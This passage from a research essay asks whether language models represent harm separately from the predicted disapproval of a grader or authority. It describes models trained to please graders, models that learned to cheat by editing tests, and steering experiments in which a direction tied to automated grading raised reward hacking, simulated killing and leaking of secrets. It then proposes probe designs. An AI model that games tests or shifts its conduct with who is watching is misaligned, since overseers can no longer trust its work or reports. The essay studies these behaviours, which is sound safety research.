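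To check the method, the researchers trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. On short Python exercises, the measure identified the right authority for all three. On three other tests, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, since gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader and learned to please users less firmly than it learned the other two habits. That is plausible, but the method's one clear failure still came in a case where the researchers knew the right answer.

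Two models from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, provided a more independent check. Redwood had trained them on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. For the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average gap in the grader's favor was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the cheating version. In Kimi K2.5, another open model, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points. Redwood had already noticed that Kimi picked up cheating less readily.

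This is good evidence that a judge's expected approval can control what a model does, but it isn't evidence about how the model represents harm. A quotation mark harms nobody, and a broken promise about a file editor has no obvious victim. The study also measured behavior rather than internal representations. A model that represents harm and disapproval separately but acts only on disapproval would show the same gap as one that represents only disapproval.

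### Adding probes to the experiment

The same formula works if *R* is a probe's average score on a fixed set of stories. A researcher could train one probe for harm and one for the owners' disapproval on stories from all four cells, then fine-tune copies of the model on documents about the owners' and inspectors' manuals. The stories would mention no rule, so the model would have to recall it. The researcher would need four copies, one for each combination of verdicts, because two copies with opposite verdicts wouldn't be enough to distinguish harm from general disapproval. The harm probe should give a story about a blinded camper the same score in all four copies. The disapproval probe's score should change with the owners' verdict but not with the inspectors'.

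Comparing the probes with behavior would then help answer two questions that people often confuse, whether the model represents harm separately from predicted disapproval and whether that representation determines what the model does. Suppose the model has to decide whether to report the leak. If the manuals don't change the harm probe's output but the model reports the leak only when the owners would want it to, the model has a separate representation of harm that doesn't determine this decision.

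Probes for graders already exist. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* describes work in which Anthropic found signs of grader awareness in the activations of Claude Opus 4.8 in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even though the model never mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, steering against a representation of the grader changed the model's behavior and lowered its reward. These methods detect that a model is taking a grader into account, but not what it expects the grader to condemn, which a test of predicted disapproval needs to measure.

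### Who grades and what they reward

Changing the judge usually also changes the standard that the judge applies. A 2026 steering experiment and a reader's reply to it show how to separate the two changes.

*Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment* used 270 pairs of prompts for Qwen3.6-27B, an open model. One prompt in each pair said that a script would verify the answer, and the other said that a human would evaluate it. The researchers took the average difference in activations between the two kinds of prompt just before the model began its reply, and used it to steer one layer while the model worked on other tasks.

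Steering towards the script made the model more likely to kill someone or pass on company secrets in simulated office scenarios. In text-based adventure games, it sought power and killed more often, but deceived people less. Steering towards the human had roughly the opposite effects. There is no obvious reason a script would reward killing, so the researchers suspect that the direction changes the model's whole character, not just its prediction of what will score well. They present this as an early result from one direction in one fairly small model.

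A reader pointed out that the prompts varied both who grades (a machine or a human) and what is graded (whether the answer is correct or how good it is overall). The reader therefore wrote four grading statements for each of 48 tasks, covering every combination. If *MC* is the average activation for a machine that checks correctness and *HQ* the average for a human who rates quality, with *MQ* and *HC* for the other two, the separate directions are

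who grades = [(*MC* − *HC*) + (*MQ* − *HQ*)] / 2

what is graded = [(*MC* − *MQ*) + (*HC* − *HQ*)] / 2

The "who grades" and "what is graded" directions add up to *MC* − *HQ*, the contrast in the original prompts. The original direction had a cosine of 0.66 with "who grades" and 0.76 with "what is graded", but only 0.12 with the interaction, which is the effect specific to particular combinations. The direction that the post named after automated grading was therefore about as much a direction for exact correctness as for automated grading.

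The reader then removed the overlap between the two directions and steered with each separately. In each cell of this table, the first figure is for steering towards a human or overall quality, and the second is for steering towards a machine or correctness.

| Direction | Killed someone | Leaked secrets | Reward-hacking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54% / 88% | 72% / 88% | 13 / 23 |
| Who grades | 72% / 72% | 72% / 72% | 12 / 23 |
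| What is graded | 56% / 78% | 50% / 92% | 18 / 15 |
| Random | 66% / 72% | 78% / 62% | 18 / 17 |

Killing and leaking seem to depend on what is graded, while reward hacking seems to depend on who grades. The reward hacking result is more convincing because the random direction hardly affected it. Every percentage is a multiple of two, which suggests about 50 runs per figure, and with so few runs a difference of 18 points could easily be chance. The random direction changed leaking by 16 points, and at three times the strength it changed leaking by 46 points, from 94 to 48 percent, so the reader trusted only the weaker setting for these scenarios. The experiment also used only one random direction. The results for killing and leaking are at best a reason to repeat the experiment with more runs and more random directions.

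The design would work well for harm and disapproval. But if a researcher contrasted owners who care about the manual with inspectors who care about injuries, the resulting direction would mix the judge's identity with the standard. It could also include harm, since a judge who cares only about injuries condemns exactly the acts that cause them. The remedy is to cross identity with standard, so that owners and inspectors each apply the manual in some stories and look for injuries in others.

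Even then, the direction for the standard is not a direction for disapproval, because a model could represent that the owners care about the manual without representing what they think of Dana. The researcher also has to vary what Dana does and look for a signal that depends on whether her act violates the standard in force.

### A probe whose sign follows the character

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, came closer to keeping the harm fixed while changing who evaluates it. They had two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, repeatedly choose which of two tasks to do, and used the choices to give each task a preference score. They then trained a linear probe to predict the scores from the models' activations. On new tasks, its predictions correlated with the scores at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen.

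For the main test, they collected 500 harmful requests, each with a harmless version on the same topic, and wrote a reply that carried out each request. They ran the probe at the end of these replies, first with the model in its usual assistant character and then with a prompt that gave it an evil character. In Gemma, the average difference in score between harmful and harmless replies (harmful minus harmless) went from −4.52 to +1.15. The harm described in the replies was the same both times, so the probe's score can't have depended on harm alone.

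The two figures also give a rough idea of how much stayed the same. If the difference is a fixed part plus one that reverses with the character, the fixed part is the average of the two figures, −1.7, and the reversing part is half the distance between them, 2.8. This assumes that the evil character likes harm as much as the assistant dislikes it. Gilg and colleagues trained a second probe on a text encoder, a model that summarizes what a text is about. Its difference went from −3.23 to −1.01, which gives a fixed part of −2.1 and a reversing part of 1.1. The wording of the prompt and reply may therefore account for some of the change in Gemma, but probably not all of it.

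The reversal appeared clearly only in Gemma, and only at the end of the reply. In Qwen, and at the end of the request in both models, the evil prompt shrank the difference but did not reverse it. A probe trained on Qwen's usual character also failed almost completely on a version of Qwen fine-tuned to be sadistic.

Gilg and colleagues could make the evil character choose harmless tasks by adding the probe's direction at the words describing those tasks. They use this result to answer the objection that the probe just measures obedience to the character prompt. If the direction represented only obedience, adding it anywhere should have pushed the evil character towards the harmful task.

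A character's preference differs from predicted disapproval. An evil character may know that people would condemn a request and like it more for that reason. When a model plays this character, the preference probe could reverse while the model's prediction of public condemnation stays the same. A useful next step would be to run three probes on the same replies, for the character's preference, ordinary people's disapproval and harm. The harmfulness direction that Zhao and colleagues distinguished from refusal could serve as a first version of the harm probe. Only the preference probe should reverse. If the harm probe reversed too, it would be hard to argue that it measures harm.

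### What an era believed and what is true

The best published evidence for a separation of this general kind concerns truth instead of harm. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) studied Llama 3.3 70B as it played 15 characters from the past, such as Charles Darwin. For each character, they had another model write false statements that people of the time believed, such as that light travels through an invisible aether, and false statements on similar topics that people of the time already rejected. The statements are therefore all false but differ in whether people of the time believed them. A model could have learned these beliefs from its training text, unlike Alice's opinions about film reviews, which were random.

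A linear probe separated the believed statements from the rejected ones with 95.2 percent accuracy. Its direction had a cosine similarity of −0.003 with that of a separately trained truth probe, about what two random directions would give.

A low cosine can mislead, as the earlier comparison of moral probes showed, so the truth probe's scores are more informative. The average score was −1.10 for falsehoods that people of the era believed, −0.97 for falsehoods they rejected, and 0.41 for true statements they accepted. Contemporary belief changed the score by about a tenth as much as actual truth did, and it lowered the score, whereas it should have raised it if the model did not separate belief from truth. The other probe's high accuracy is harder to interpret because the two sets of falsehoods were generated with different instructions. One set of instructions called for superseded theories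 and the other allowed fabricated historical claims, so the probe may partly detect the type of statement.

If harm works like truth, a model could represent that a Victorian employer saw nothing wrong with beating a servant and still represent the servant's injuries. But truth may be easier to separate from opinion than harm is. Text often states outright that people once believed something false, which helps a model distinguish truth from opinion. People who disagree about wrongdoing often disagree about victims too, as the psychologists' studies showed.

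Telling the model to be Darwin or one of the other characters also lowered the truth scores of both true and false statements, but it lowered them least for falsehoods that the character would have believed. A harm probe's scores might likewise change a little with the judge even if the model represents harm separately from predicted disapproval. Researchers should therefore compare any change with the change on stories that the judge has no view about, instead of expecting no change at all.

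### When a new judge changes the harm

A judge's standards can be evidence about the facts. If inspectors forbid opening a valve at night, a sensible reader may conclude that the gas is more dangerous at night. A harm probe that responds to the inspectors' rule could then be working correctly. This is another case of belief transfer, in which the model infers what is true from what an authority wants. Using two authorities with opposing standards removes the effect only if the model treats them as equally reliable.

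Arbitrary standards are safer because a rule the owners chose by tossing a coin contains no information about the gas. Stating the injuries explicitly and taking the probe's reading after that sentence also helps, since the model then has little left to guess about the harm. A researcher can then ask the model, under each judge, who ended up worse off. Stories in which the answer changes with the judge shouldn't count, because they don't keep the harm fixed.

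Condemnation can harm the person condemned. If the owners condemn Dana, she may lose her job, so a perfect harm probe should respond to their verdict. The leak story avoids this problem only if Dana has nothing to fear from the owners, for example because she retired the day before they read the report. Otherwise the researcher has to count harm to the campers separately from harm to Dana. The sacred pond story has the same problem, because draining the pond harms nobody but the farmer may well suffer when the village shuns him or her.

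### When fine-tuning changes the measurement

Fine-tuning changes a model, so results from a fine-tuned copy may not hold for the original. At the early o3 checkpoint, both copies broke their promises less often than the original did. The researchers suspect that the documents discussed honesty so much that they made the model more honest, whatever the grader rewarded. Comparing the two copies cancels only the effects they share, so any effect specific to one set of documents would remain.

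Another problem for probes is that fine-tuning can rotate the direction they read, sometimes much further than the 35 degrees reported earlier for harmful requests. Sturgeon and colleagues retrained their truth probe on each altered model and measured the cosine between the new direction and the original. After ordinary fine-tuning on a character's answers, the cosine was about 0.97 at one layer and 0.82 at a deeper one. After a more thorough procedure for training a character's outlook, it was 0.40 at the deeper layer. After training that made the model broadly misaligned, it was about 0.58.

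Suppose a model's harm direction rotated until its cosine similarity with the original direction was 0.40, while the harm signal stayed just as strong. The original probe would register only 40 percent of the signal, and the model would seem to have stopped representing harm. A probe retrained on the new model would recover the signal but could also learn something the original didn't measure, so researchers should report results from both. Sturgeon and colleagues did, and found that the two can disagree. Under the more thorough character training, both probes gave higher truth scores to the era's false beliefs, but only the retrained probe gave lower scores to modern truths rejected in that era.

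A story like Dana's may not require changing the model's weights. The o3 researchers needed fine-tuning because their judge was supposed to be real, and an odd claim about a model's own grader is open to doubt. That problem doesn't arise when the owners of a fictional chemical plant follow a peculiar manual, so a researcher can change the manual in the prompt and keep the same model and probe. Fine-tuning is worth the extra work for testing whether a model's own conduct depends on the approval of its actual graders.
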